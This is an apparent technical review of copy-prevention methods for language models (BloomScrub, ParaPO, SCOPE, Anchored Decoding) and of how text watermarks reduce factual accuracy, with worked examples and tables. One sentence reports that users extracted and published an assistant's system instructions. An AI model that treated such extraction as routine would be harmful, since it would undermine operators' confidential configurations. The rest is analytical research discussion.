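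These counts are approximate. The screening software searches for more than 7,000 suspect expressions, and Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues found 48 false positives among 200 results they checked (*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*). Papers about tortured phrases can also trigger the software. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expected it to be flagged and relied on the human check that follows screening.

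Synonym tools are much cruder than a modern language model, which has seen "random forest" often enough to treat it as a fixed term. The tortured phrases are therefore better evidence about the requirement to reword than about the model. A test for matching words accepts any change of wording, so "arbitrary timberland" passes as easily as a careful paraphrase.

### Limits on the length of quotations

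Some assistants work under a milder rule that allows only short quotations. Search instructions for Anthropic's Claude, which users extracted and published in May 2025, allowed only one quotation per answer from the search results, of fewer than fifteen words. They also barred the model from reproducing song lyrics.

A model that knows the limit in advance can plan around it, which a model under MemFree cannot. Fifteen words are also enough for nearly any name, date, dose or technical term. Problems arise with longer statements whose parts depend on each other, such as this invented 23-word lease clause: "The tenant may end this lease after twelve months, provided that the tenant has given two months' written notice and owes no rent." An assistant could quote the first nine words exactly and still mislead the tenant, because the conditions come afterwards. It could also quote the opening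 and paraphrase the rest as "with proper notice", which omits the two-month period, the requirement that notice be in writing, and the condition that no rent is owed.

When two sides disagree, a limit of one quotation per answer lets the assistant quote only one of them. It has to paraphrase the other, and the reader may think the quoted side is more definite or better documented.

A large study published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of assistants' answers about the news. Some answers contained altered or invented quotations. The study doesn't show whether limits on quotation caused these errors, because it did not compare the same assistant with and without such a limit, and models also misquote without one. A company that can edit its own assistant's instructions could easily run that comparison, which could settle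 the question.

### Wording that a paraphrase cannot replace

In a law, small words often determine who must do what. The EU's data protection regulation gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach after becoming aware of it. A reader of the paraphrase "Companies must report a breach within 72 hours" could easily count from the breach itself, which may have happened months earlier. Legal drafters also give ordinary words special meanings. If an act defines "vehicle" to include bicycles, a summary that says "car" misstates who has to obey the act. Copyright gives little reason to paraphrase laws, at least in the United States, where nobody owns the text of a statute.

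Rewording can also change what a definition covers. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. "A number that only 1 and itself divide" is shorter and more natural, but it includes 1, which is not prime. A reader who doesn't already know the definition has no reason to suspect an error.

A poem can lose its ambiguity when it is summarized. Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken" ends with "And that has made all the difference", and readers have long disagreed about whether the speaker means it. If a summary says that the choice changed the speaker's life for the better, its reader gets one interpretation and doesn't learn that it is disputed. The poem's sound and rhythm are lost too, but readers of a summary expect that.

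When a statement is disputed, the dispute may be about its exact words. If a minister says that she "did not knowingly mislead" parliament, the paraphrase "The minister denied misleading parliament" attributes a stronger denial to her. If it later turns out that parliament was misled, the paraphrase will make it look as if she lied, even though her actual statement may have been true. Quoting her four words avoids this problem, and even a strict limit on quotation allows a quotation that short.

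## Rewriting, retraining and second models as ways to prevent copying

Other ways to prevent copying leave more room to find a good wording than a token filter such as MemFree does. Software can rewrite a whole copied passage once the answer is finished. A developer can also retrain the model to copy less, or use a second model that was not trained on the protected text to restrain the first one while it writes.

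### Rewriting only the passages that match

BloomScrub, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for long copied passages, starts after the model has written a complete answer. It looks up each 25-character run of the answer in a Bloom filter of the protected texts, ignoring spacing, punctuation and capitalization. It then joins consecutive overlapping matches, so 30 in a row count as one match of 54 characters.

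If the longest match is below a limit set by the developer, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise the system sends the answer to a rewriting model, with a list of the matching passages and an instruction to reword them. It checks each new version the same way and repeats the process until no match reaches the limit or the allowed number of attempts runs out. If the attempts run out, the developer can have the system return the text anyway or decline to answer.

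A Bloom filter never misses an entry, so declining to output matches guarantees that no user receives a word-for-word copy of the length the filter checks. But the filter compares only strings of characters, so a close paraphrase of a whole article would pass, as would a wrong fact.

Unlike MemFree, the rewriting model can restructure a sentence while keeping its date. For example, it can change "After months of talks the treaty was signed in 1848" to "The two sides signed in 1848, after months of negotiation". But the model receives only the draft and the list of matches, not the source article or the user's question, so it cannot check that its new wording still agrees with the source.

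### Does the rewriting preserve quality?

In their tests on New York Times and CNN articles, Zhang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. A model judge scored each continuation out of 5 for faithfulness (how much of the real continuation it contained) and for freedom from invented information. Answer F1 comes from separate questions about the articles.

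| Articles and method | Match over 50 characters | Answer F1 | Faithfulness | Freedom from invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times, no protection | 62.5% | 47.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Times, MemFree | 33.4% | 45.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Times, BloomScrub | 10.9% | 47.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| CNN, no protection | 58.3% | 27.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| CNN, MemFree | 24.1% | 25.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| CNN, BloomScrub | 5.6% | 27.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

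BloomScrub removed more copying than any other method in the test. It almost eliminated matches over 100 characters, which appeared in about a fifth of unprotected continuations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BloomScrub causes almost no loss of usefulness, and that every method except R-CAD preserves the quality of the information.

The F1 scores agree with that, but they are weak evidence, because the short answers probably almost never triggered the rewriting loop.

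On the long continuations, the claim that BloomScrub preserved quality is fair for the Times articles but too generous for the CNN ones. On the CNN articles, its score for faithfulness fell by 0.3 and its score for freedom from invention fell by 0.4. R-CAD, the one method that the researchers say damages quality, lost 0.4 and 0.7 on the same articles. On the Times articles, BloomScrub lost only 0.1 and 0.2, and without confidence intervals those drops could be chance.

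MemFree lost only 0.1 on each CNN score, but it left four times as many continuations with a long match as BloomScrub did. A continuation that copies the article is bound to be faithful to it, so BloomScrub scored lower partly because it removed more copied text. A fair comparison would need a stricter MemFree setting that removed as much.

Another test suggests that the damage comes from rewriting itself. When the researchers asked for a rewrite without supplying the list of matches, the quality scores stayed within 0.1 of BloomScrub's, but the share of continuations with a long match rose to 16.8% for the Times and 12.1% for CNN. So the list helps to remove copying without visibly lowering quality. The rewriting model was another Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger model might do less damage.

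One of the paper's examples is about trials of Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, in boys and men. In BloomScrub's version, 70% of vaccinated men had a significant reduction in genital warts, "resulting in an 89% decrease". The sentence reads smoothly, but a reader can't tell whether the vaccine worked for 70% of the men or cut the number of warts by 89%. The text also calls the results "remarkable", whereas the article's opening attributes the case for vaccinating boys to the manufacturer. The first model may have made these mistakes before the rewriting began, and the rewriting model didn't have the article to check them against.

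When the system was set to decline at 50 characters, long matches fell to zero. At least 10.9% of the Times prompts and 5.6% of the CNN prompts must have ended in a refusal, since that many continuations had a long match without this setting. The average score for freedom from invention rose, from 2.1 to 2.4 for the Times, because refusals contain no invented content. Relevance fell from 2.9 to 2.6.

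Names would cause many of these refusals. Among the long matches that survived rewriting, 27.2% in the Times set and 43.3% in the CNN set contained a name of at least 30 characters, compared with 12.0% and 10.5% without protection. The rewriting model changed much of the wording it could but left many names alone, as a reader would want. But if the developer then sets the system to decline when a match reaches 50 characters, the user never sees an answer that gives the full 62-character name of the Fundamentalist Church. Exempting names from the check would avoid this.

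### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself in *ParaPO*. To find text it had memorised, they gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared the 32 tokens it produced next with the original text. They kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrase each one.

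They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard way to teach a model to prefer one text to another. For a memorised passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − ln(p(x)/p₀(x))])

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, p is the probability under the model in training, β is a scaling factor, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the paraphrase and halves that of the memorised passage, the difference in brackets becomes ln 4, and at β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

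The formula has no term for accuracy, so if the larger model put a wrong date in a paraphrase, the training would teach the smaller model to prefer the wrong date.

The table gives results for two base models as percentages. The first two rows show the share of passages that each model largely reproduced when given the opening. The third shows the share of 11-grams in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile.

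| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With ParaPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | With ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied web passages | 33.4 | 21.6 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| Copied book passages | 15.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Copied 11-grams in creative writing | 17.3 | 12.9 | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.0 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| School mathematics | 58.0 | 53.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Reasoning | 63.3 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
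| Quotations on request | 26.5 | 1.5 | 31.0 | 12.5 |

The training passages came from web pages, yet Llama almost stopped copying books as well. Two methods that made Llama forget a specific set of books removed nearly all copying from those books, but left its creative writing about as derivative as before. Training on the paraphrases alone, without the memorised versions for comparison, reduced book copying only to 11.8%. Training on pairs built from random web text did no better, at 12.6%.

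Llama lost between 2.8 and 4.5 points on the tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, while Qwen lost a point on one and gained on two. Both lost much more of their ability to quote, which was tested with requests for the opening of a public-domain book or the text of a poem. A paraphrase doesn't answer such a request, and copyright gives no reason to withhold those texts.

In Llama's stories, the share of 5-grams found in the Pile barely fell, from 99.0% to 98.4%, while the share of 11-grams fell from 17.3% to 14.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to leave a memorised passage only after following it for a while. If so, ParaPO acts as late in the sentence as MemFree does, but no rule forces the trained model to give up the correct word there.

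None of these tests shows whether the new wording was true.

### Keeping quotation available

A second version of ParaPO lets the developer control quotation through the system prompt. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, half the training pairs came with the system prompt "Copying: No" and were used as before. The others came with "Copying: Yes", and the researchers reversed the preference in these pairs so that the model learned to favour the memorised wording. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

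| Test | Original model | "Copying: Yes" | "Copying: No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied web passages | 19.9% | 16.1% | 7.6% |
| Copied 11-grams in creative writing | 8.7% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Quotations on request | 28.0% | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 78.2 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

Telling the original model not to reproduce its training data reduced web copying only to 16.0%, so the training made the instruction far more effective. The training did not erase the memorised text, which the model can still reproduce when the prompt allows it. Retaining the text is good for fidelity, but it would not help a developer before a court that, like the one in Munich, treats memorised text as a copy in itself.

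Someone also has to choose the right setting, and one setting applies to the whole answer. If a student asks for an explanation of a poem and its exact last line, the explanation needs new wording but the last line has to be quoted. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with only two fixed prompts, and left finer control to later work.

Without the ordinary preference data, "Copying: No" cut web copying to 0.1%, so a developer who looked only at copying would have chosen that version. But it also removed all quotation and lowered the instruction-following score to 53.2.

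### Switching off internal features

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) changes the model's internal state while the model writes. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this state into many separate features, to find the 1,000 features that are most reliably more active on copyrighted text than on general text. At each step, it sets any of these features to zero if it is strongly active.

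On questions about blocked news articles, Gemma 2 9B scored an F1 of 60.9 without protection, 59.4 with SCOPE and 55.9 with MemFree. SCOPE also had a higher win rate against copying than MemFree, 71.7% compared with 64.5%. But one of the three measures behind that rate is embedding similarity, so output that departs from an article's meaning, and not just its wording, can raise a method's score. The researchers found that the features represent things such as dialogue and plot transitions, which are common in unprotected text.

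### Staying close to a model that never saw the text

A model cannot have memorised a novel that was never in its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak used this idea in 2023 to define *near access-freeness*, a limit on how far a model's output may depart from that of a "safe" model trained only on permitted text. In the version that He and colleagues use, the following must hold for every prompt and every length of answer:

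KL(protected model ‖ safe model) ≤ K

The divergence compares the two models' probability distributions over whole texts. He and colleagues use natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At K = 0 the protected model writes exactly like the safe one. A larger K lets it draw more on the stronger model's knowledge, including any passages that model has memorised.

Their method, Anchored Decoding, enforces this limit one token at a time. At each step the software runs both models, the strong "risky" one and the safe one. Among all distributions that stay within the step's budget of divergence from the safe model, it chooses the one closest to the risky model. That turns out to be a weighted geometric mean:

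p(token) = safe(token)ʷ × risky(token)¹⁻ʷ / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the software searches for the smallest weight w that keeps the result within the budget.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The risky model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the safe model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first token gets √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and the second gets √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4. This mixture diverges from the safe model by 0.38 nats, so the software uses it when the budget for the step is 0.38 nats. With a budget of 1.15 nats or more, the software uses the risky model's probabilities unchanged, and with a budget of zero it uses the safe model's.

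Cutting the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is the intended effect if the token is the next word of a protected novel, but the formula makes the same cut if the token is the correct year of a treaty that the safe model has no information about.

### Saving the budget for when it matters

The developer sets an allowance per token, called k. In many places the two models' predictions are nearly the same, so following the risky model uses almost none of the allowance. Anchored Decoding carries the unused part forward to later tokens. With k = 1 nat, if the first three tokens use 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 nats, the fourth may use up to 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 nats. The model can then use a large part of the allowance on one word that the safe model gives a low probability, such as an unusual name.

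The budget also starts lower when the prompt looks memorised. For each token of the prompt, the software takes the logarithm of the risky model's probability divided by the safe model's, and counts negative values as zero. It averages the five largest values and subtracts the result from the budget. A token with a probability of 0.9 under the risky model and 0.001 under the safe model has a value of 6.8 nats. If the software subtracts 5 nats and k is 1, the first five tokens of the answer come from the safe model alone, and the sixth has a budget of 1 nat.

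This front-loading works because copying tends to begin early. He and colleagues gave the models the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, cut off after "even church clocks". Llama 3.1 70B continued with "tolling the hour" and reproduced 15 words of the original. With allowances between 1 and 10 nats per token, the output had a full stop there instead, as the safe model's did, and then diverged from the novel. At 15 nats, the original sentence reappeared. Changing a single token at the start was enough to lead the model away from the memorised passage.

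The method requires access to both models' probabilities and takes about 1.1 times as long to generate text. A slower version works on bytes (units of stored text, usually one per English letter) and can pair models with different vocabularies.

### How much each method keeps

TokenSwap and CP-Fuse also combine two models. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of 110 common words from the smaller model and the rest from the larger one. Changing the common words in a memorised sentence is often enough to stop the copying, and the larger model still supplies names and numbers, which it is more likely to get right. But the list includes "before", "after", "without", "may" and "must", which can determine what a contract or a medicine label means.

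CP-Fuse computes a distribution as close as possible to both models at once. Its designers meant it for two equally capable models trained on separate texts, so that no protected work appears in both. He and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one, so their results are weak evidence of how CP-Fuse performs under its intended conditions.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B, a small safe model they trained on openly licensed text. Factuality is the FActScore on biographies, and fluency is a model judge's score out of 5. "Copying removed" is an average calculated from their six measures of copying from novels.

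| Method | Copying removed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 2 | 98% | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| TokenSwap | 93% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| MemFree, n = 3 | 90% | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| CP-Fuse | 97% | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| Safe model alone | 100% | 0.09 | 3.0 |

The published comparison uses the k = 5 row, the best-scoring setting above the 75% threshold. This slightly favors Anchored Decoding, because every other method in the table removed more copying. But it still leads in a stricter comparison at k = 2, where it removed more copying than any other method and kept nearly all of the unprotected model's factuality. The difference between 0.53 and 0.52 is within the variation between runs, so the method does not make the model more accurate.

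MemFree's row shows poor results for a different reason. At n = 3, it blocks any run of three tokens that appears in the retrieved text, which rules out many ordinary phrases. At n = 10, it kept a factuality score of 0.51 but removed only about 37% of the copying.

These factuality scores come from biographies, where Anchored Decoding's limit may rarely have been active. Even on prompts from protected novels, He and colleagues report that the limit was seldom active at k = 3 in the examples they traced. The high scores therefore mainly show that the method leaves ordinary factual writing unchanged, which is valuable. They don't show whether the method preserves the facts in a protected book when the limit is active.

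There is some evidence on other tasks at k = 1.5, where almost no measurable copying remained. The score for news summaries, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 0.156 to 0.139. The share of short programming problems solved fell from 50.6% to 48.8%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions barely changed.

### How a weak safe model passes on its ignorance

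At tighter settings, the safe model's gaps in knowledge cause errors in the combined text. Asked for a biography of IU, a South Korean singer, TinyComma alone described a male American singer who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. With k = 0.1, the combined text still called IU American. With k = 0.5, it gave her correct date of birth and some of her real songs, but placed her birth in Los Angeles. It described her as South Korean and born in Seoul only at k = 1.

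The version with k = 0.5 is the most misleading of these, because a reader who checked the date or the song titles would find them correct. Across all biographies, factuality was 0.24 at that setting, less than half the unprotected score, while fluency was still 3.52.

Biographies of lesser-known people are the least accurate. Llama 3.1 70B by itself correctly described Alma Katsu as an American novelist. When it was paired with a larger safe model, Comma 7B, at a byte-level allowance of 0.1, the biography described her as a salsa dancer who founded a club in New York. At an allowance of 1, where average factuality was already 0.51, it still described her as a painter born in Tokyo. The average hides such errors because the safe model contains more information about famous people, so stating facts about them uses less of the allowance.

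He and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap between the two models can mean that the risky one has memorised a protected sentence, or only that it has learned a rare fact. They sorted the biographies by how well known their subjects were and found that accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people as the allowance rose. Part of that difference in accuracy remains at any setting, because the unprotected model is also less reliable about obscure people.

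A better safe model reduces the loss of factual accuracy. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the risky model and the smallest byte-level allowance, factuality was 0.14 with TinyComma and 0.20 with Comma 7B. Both scores are poor, and even Comma 7B on its own scored only 0.16. Training the safe model on openly licensed text that covers more people and events would help, because the risky model uses almost none of the allowance when it states a fact the safe model has already learned.

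### What the guarantee does not cover

He and colleagues prove that the total divergence, averaged over the texts the method can produce, is at most K. A larger K rules out less copying. At k = 5, the total budget for 200 tokens is 1,000 nats. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a protected 50-token passage a probability of 5%. A model that reproduced the passage every time would diverge from the safe model by 50 × ln 20, or about 150 nats. The budget for 50 tokens is 250 nats, less the initial deduction, so the guarantee could still allow the passage to be copied.

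At k = 1.5 the budget for the passage is 75 nats, so a model could satisfy the definition while copying the passage about half the time, though not every time. Anchored Decoding copied far less than this in the experiments, so a developer who adopts it at such settings is relying far more on those measurements than on the proof.

The researchers also derive a stricter version in which no individual text may be more than eᴷ times as probable as under the safe model. In the example with a budget of 75 nats, this caps the probability of the passage at e⁻⁷⁵, which is practically zero. In their tests, this version gave a better balance between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factuality.

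Both versions depend on the safe model not having learned protected text. But openly licensed blogs and forums can contain famous lines from protected books, and the safe model may have learned these lines. A small divergence also does not determine whether a text infringes copyright, since a court may look at plot, characters or overall impression.

The largest gap concerns text in the prompt, which He and colleagues exclude from their study. When an assistant fetches a news article and adds it to both models' prompts, the safe model can copy from it too. Both models then predict the same next word, so copying uses hardly any of the budget. BloomScrub's check would still find the match if the article is on its list.

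## Watermarks and factual accuracy

A watermark makes a language model favour some tokens over others without forbidding any. In ordinary prose the favoured tokens are often harmless alternatives, but the watermark also affects dates, doses and names, where a different token can change the facts. Developers who have to mark their text under EU law need a pattern that detectors can find reliably, and some designs can provide one only by interfering more with the wording.

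### The green-list watermark

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known watermark design, KGW, in 2023. Before the model generates each token, the software combines the preceding tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number. It uses that number to select part of the vocabulary, often half, as the *green list*. It then adds a fixed boost, δ, to the score of every green token before applying the softmax. This multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ before rescaling.

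Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.7, a wrong rival has 0.2, and all other tokens share 0.1. If only the rival is green and δ is 2, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. The weights now add up to 2.28, so the right token falls to 0.7/2.28 = 0.31 and the rival rises to 0.65. With a different key the result could be the opposite, because the lists have nothing to do with meaning:

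| Which of the two is green | Right token | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Right token only | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Rival only | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The right token's average probability is only two points below the original 0.70. But most facts in a supplied document start with a much higher probability, and there the boost can do more harm than good. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 and the rival 0.01, putting only the right token on the green list barely raises its probability, while putting only the rival on it raises the rival's to about 0.07. The average chance of an error rises from 1% to 2.3%. An answer with ten such tokens would then be fully correct about 80% of the time instead of 90%.

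In the 0.7 example, software that always picks the most probable token would also choose the rival, because the boost of 2 exceeds the correct token's lead of 1.25 (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.2).

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. About 1% of unmarked texts of that length contain 117 or more (58.5%) by chance. In a text of 50 tokens, the detector needs 34 green tokens (68%) to keep the false-positive rate at about 1%, so a developer who wants to recognise watermarked short answers has to use a larger boost.

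### Gumbel sampling

Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner presented a different approach in 2022, which leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. For every token in the vocabulary, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) gives the rule as picking the token with the highest ln p − ln(−ln r), where p is the model's probability for that token. This is equivalent to picking the token with the highest r^(1/p), which is easier to work with.

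In the same example, let r be 0.3 for the right token and 0.8 for the rival. The right token scores 0.3^(1/0.7) = 0.18 and the rival scores 0.8^(1/0.2) = 0.33, so the rival wins unless another token scores higher. Across all possible keys, the right token wins exactly 70% of the time, as in ordinary sampling. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values of r.

With one fixed key, Gumbel sampling always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If ordinary sampling gives the wrong date to 30% of users who type the same question, Gumbel sampling gives it to either all of them or none. The average error rate over many questions stays the same, but a user who asks again to check an answer will get the same one.

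### SynthID's tournament

Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and the same token can appear more than once. A function based on the watermarking key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates are paired at random, and the one with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. Each round uses a new set of zeros and ones, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector averages these numbers over the whole text, and the average should be about 0.5 if there is no watermark.

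If the rival has a 1 in one round and every other token has a 0, the right token can win only when the rival isn't in the pair. Both candidates are the right token with probability 0.49. The right token is paired with a token other than the rival with probability 0.14, and it wins half of those ties. Its probability therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.49 + 0.07 = 0.56, while the rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If only the right token has a 1, its probability rises to 0.91. Its average over all combinations of zeros and ones is exactly 0.70.

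Google normally uses 30 rounds. Later rounds add less to the pattern because earlier ones have already removed much of the model's uncertainty.

Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark *non-distortionary* if it preserves the model's probabilities on average over the random numbers. They distinguish several strengths of this property, the weakest of which covers only a single token. It doesn't extend to a whole answer, because the same four tokens can occur twice. The software would then produce the same zeros and ones and favour the same continuation, which can make the text loop. SynthID avoids this by leaving a token unmarked if it has already used the preceding four tokens as a seed in that answer. SynthID also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the text easier to detect but lowers its quality.

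### How many facts each watermark costs

Ye and colleagues tested six watermarks on three open models, with 1,000 pairs of answers for each condition. The supplied text, a Wikipedia passage, always contained the correct facts. The questions were split equally among numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptions.

The table shows the net factual loss for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The columns give the share of watermarked texts that the detector recognised with a 1% false positive rate.

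| Watermark | 50% recognised | 90% recognised | 98% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Gumbel-Max is the Gumbel sampling described above, and GumbelSoft is a variant meant to give more varied answers. DiPmark reweights the probabilities in a way that preserves them on average. The other two models gave similar results. At 90% recognition, KGW lowered Mistral 7B's score by 14.4 points and Qwen 2.5 14B's by 13.7, while SynthID-style marking lowered their scores by 2.9 and 2.4 points.

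SWEET did worst, even though it applies a green list only where the model is uncertain about the next token. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens were above SWEET's threshold for uncertainty, so leaving predictable tokens alone did not protect them. A model may be uncertain among several plausible numbers even when the supplied text contains only one of them, and SWEET then applies the green list to the number.

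KGW reduced the accuracy of numbers and dates more than that of identifiers and descriptions. In one answer about a patient's blood sugar, the unmarked text correctly gave a fasting range of 145–162 mg/dL, a peak of 210 and a night-time low of 78. The watermarked text gave a fasting range of 145–160, a peak of "200–210" and a low of about 73, which are all believable readings.

### How an earlier word can cause a later error

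The boost can directly cause the model to choose a wrong token, as in the worked example. Ye and colleagues also identify an indirect cause: words the watermark has already changed can make the model rely less on the source. In their example, the source describes a meeting on May 12, and the watermark replaces "meeting" with "session", which is harmless by itself. But after "The session is on", the model relies less on the source sentence that contains the date, and a small boost is enough to produce "May 21" instead of "May 12".

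To separate the two causes, they watermarked the ordinary words of an answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. They measured *attention*, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weight on the tokens that contained the answer fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect. The watermark could have caused this only through the words already written.

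They also asked three questions about the same passage in one prompt and moved one of them from first place to second and then third. In watermarked text, the later the model answered the question, the less attention it gave to the evidence. The effect was much smaller without a watermark.

A low attention weight doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a passage. The error rates are stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the watermark's direct push on factual tokens, this prevented about the same number of errors throughout the answer, but the remaining errors became more common further on. After about 70 tokens, they accounted for most of the lost accuracy. A one-line answer may therefore lose less accuracy than the fourth paragraph of a report, even if the watermark is equally strong in both.

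### Keeping the watermark away from the facts

The researchers' first fix stops the watermark from changing the scores of factual tokens. Before the model starts writing, software searches the supplied text for names, dates, numbers and codes, and lists their tokens. The second fix raises the attention weight on the factual parts of the source by an amount that depends on how strongly the text so far is watermarked and how far along the answer is. The researchers fitted that amount on separate examples.

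After adding each fix, they adjusted the watermark again until the detector recognised the same share of texts, which makes this a matched comparison. These are the losses for Llama 3.1 8B with KGW:

| Setting | 50% recognised | 90% recognised | 98% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark alone | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| With factual tokens protected | 1.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| With attention restored as well | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

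At 90% recognition, protecting the tokens removed about four fifths of the loss. Restoring attention removed more than half of the remaining loss, which supports the idea that weakened attention causes errors. Together, the two fixes slowed the model by only about 1%.

However, the published formula for the first fix has a gap. It leaves the right token's score unchanged but can still boost a wrong token that does not occur in the source. In the worked example, the right token would still fall to 0.31 when the rival is green, and it would no longer gain when it is green itself. Its average would be 0.50, worse than the 0.68 without the fix. Elsewhere Ye and colleagues describe the fix as limiting changes at factual positions, so their software may leave the whole step unmarked. Alternatively, most of the wrong answers may have consisted of tokens from elsewhere in the source, which the list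 also covers. It would be safer to switch the watermark off for the whole step.

At 98% recognition, 6.3 points of loss remain even with both fixes. In one case, the watermarked text contained "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange" before the repair. The repaired version gave the right fasting range but continued with "Specific value was not listed", although the source gave both the peak and the low. A reader who believed this might stop looking for those values.

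Both fixes need a source text in which software can find the facts, so they don't help when the model answers from memory. The attention fix also requires access to the model's internals.

In *Learning to Watermark*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to decide which tokens to mark, based on the preceding text, the model's uncertainty and the share of tokens already marked. This is more flexible than SWEET's single threshold. But part of the training rewards the network for keeping the embedding of the marked text close to that of the unmarked text. Changing a date barely changes the embedding, so this reward does little to teach the network to avoid marking dates.

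### A loss that should not exist

DiPmark, Gumbel-Max and SynthID-style marking reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 7.3 points at 90% recognition, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile with the mathematics. If a scheme gives every possible answer the same probability as ordinary sampling, on average over keys, then it also gives the correct answers the same total probability, so its average accuracy can't fall.

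Ye and colleagues reply that even such a scheme can lead a particular answer away from the evidence. That explains why some right answers become wrong, but wrong answers should become right equally often. The Unbiased Watermark, a related design, made 71 right answers wrong and only 35 wrong answers right (the 7.1% and 3.5% mentioned earlier). If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided against the watermark would occur about once in 3,000 trials. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, at least if the answers are independent.

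The answers may not be independent if the researchers used a single key, and the appendix doesn't specify whether they did. With one key, two answers that reach the same few words get the same random numbers for the next word, so an unlucky draw after a common phrase such as "the date is" could cause errors in many answers at once. The true margin of error would then be wider than the usual formula gives. But a fixed key is as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it, and it should not shift the results for several watermark designs in the same direction on three different models.

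Temperature is a more likely explanation, since it may have differed between marked and unmarked text in the main experiment. The standard settings used a temperature of 0.7 for both, but according to the appendix, the settings are the same "unless an experiment explicitly varies watermark strength or detectability". The main experiment varied the strength to reach recognition rates of 50%, 90% and 98%.

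Gumbel sampling has no equivalent of KGW's adjustable boost, so Verma and colleagues could make the Gumbel watermark stronger or weaker only by changing the temperature. Ye and colleagues don't explain what they changed to adjust the watermark's strength. If they raised the temperature for the marked text alone, accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to the key. In the worked example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 lowers the right token's probability from 0.81 to 0.70.

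The results also suggest that the researchers strengthened the watermark in a way that changed the model's probabilities. Gumbel-Max lost 0.6 points at the lowest recognition rate and 5.5 at the highest. If they had used a method that preserved the probabilities, such as marking more tokens, the loss should have been close to zero at every level. SynthID's distortionary setting would produce a similar rise.

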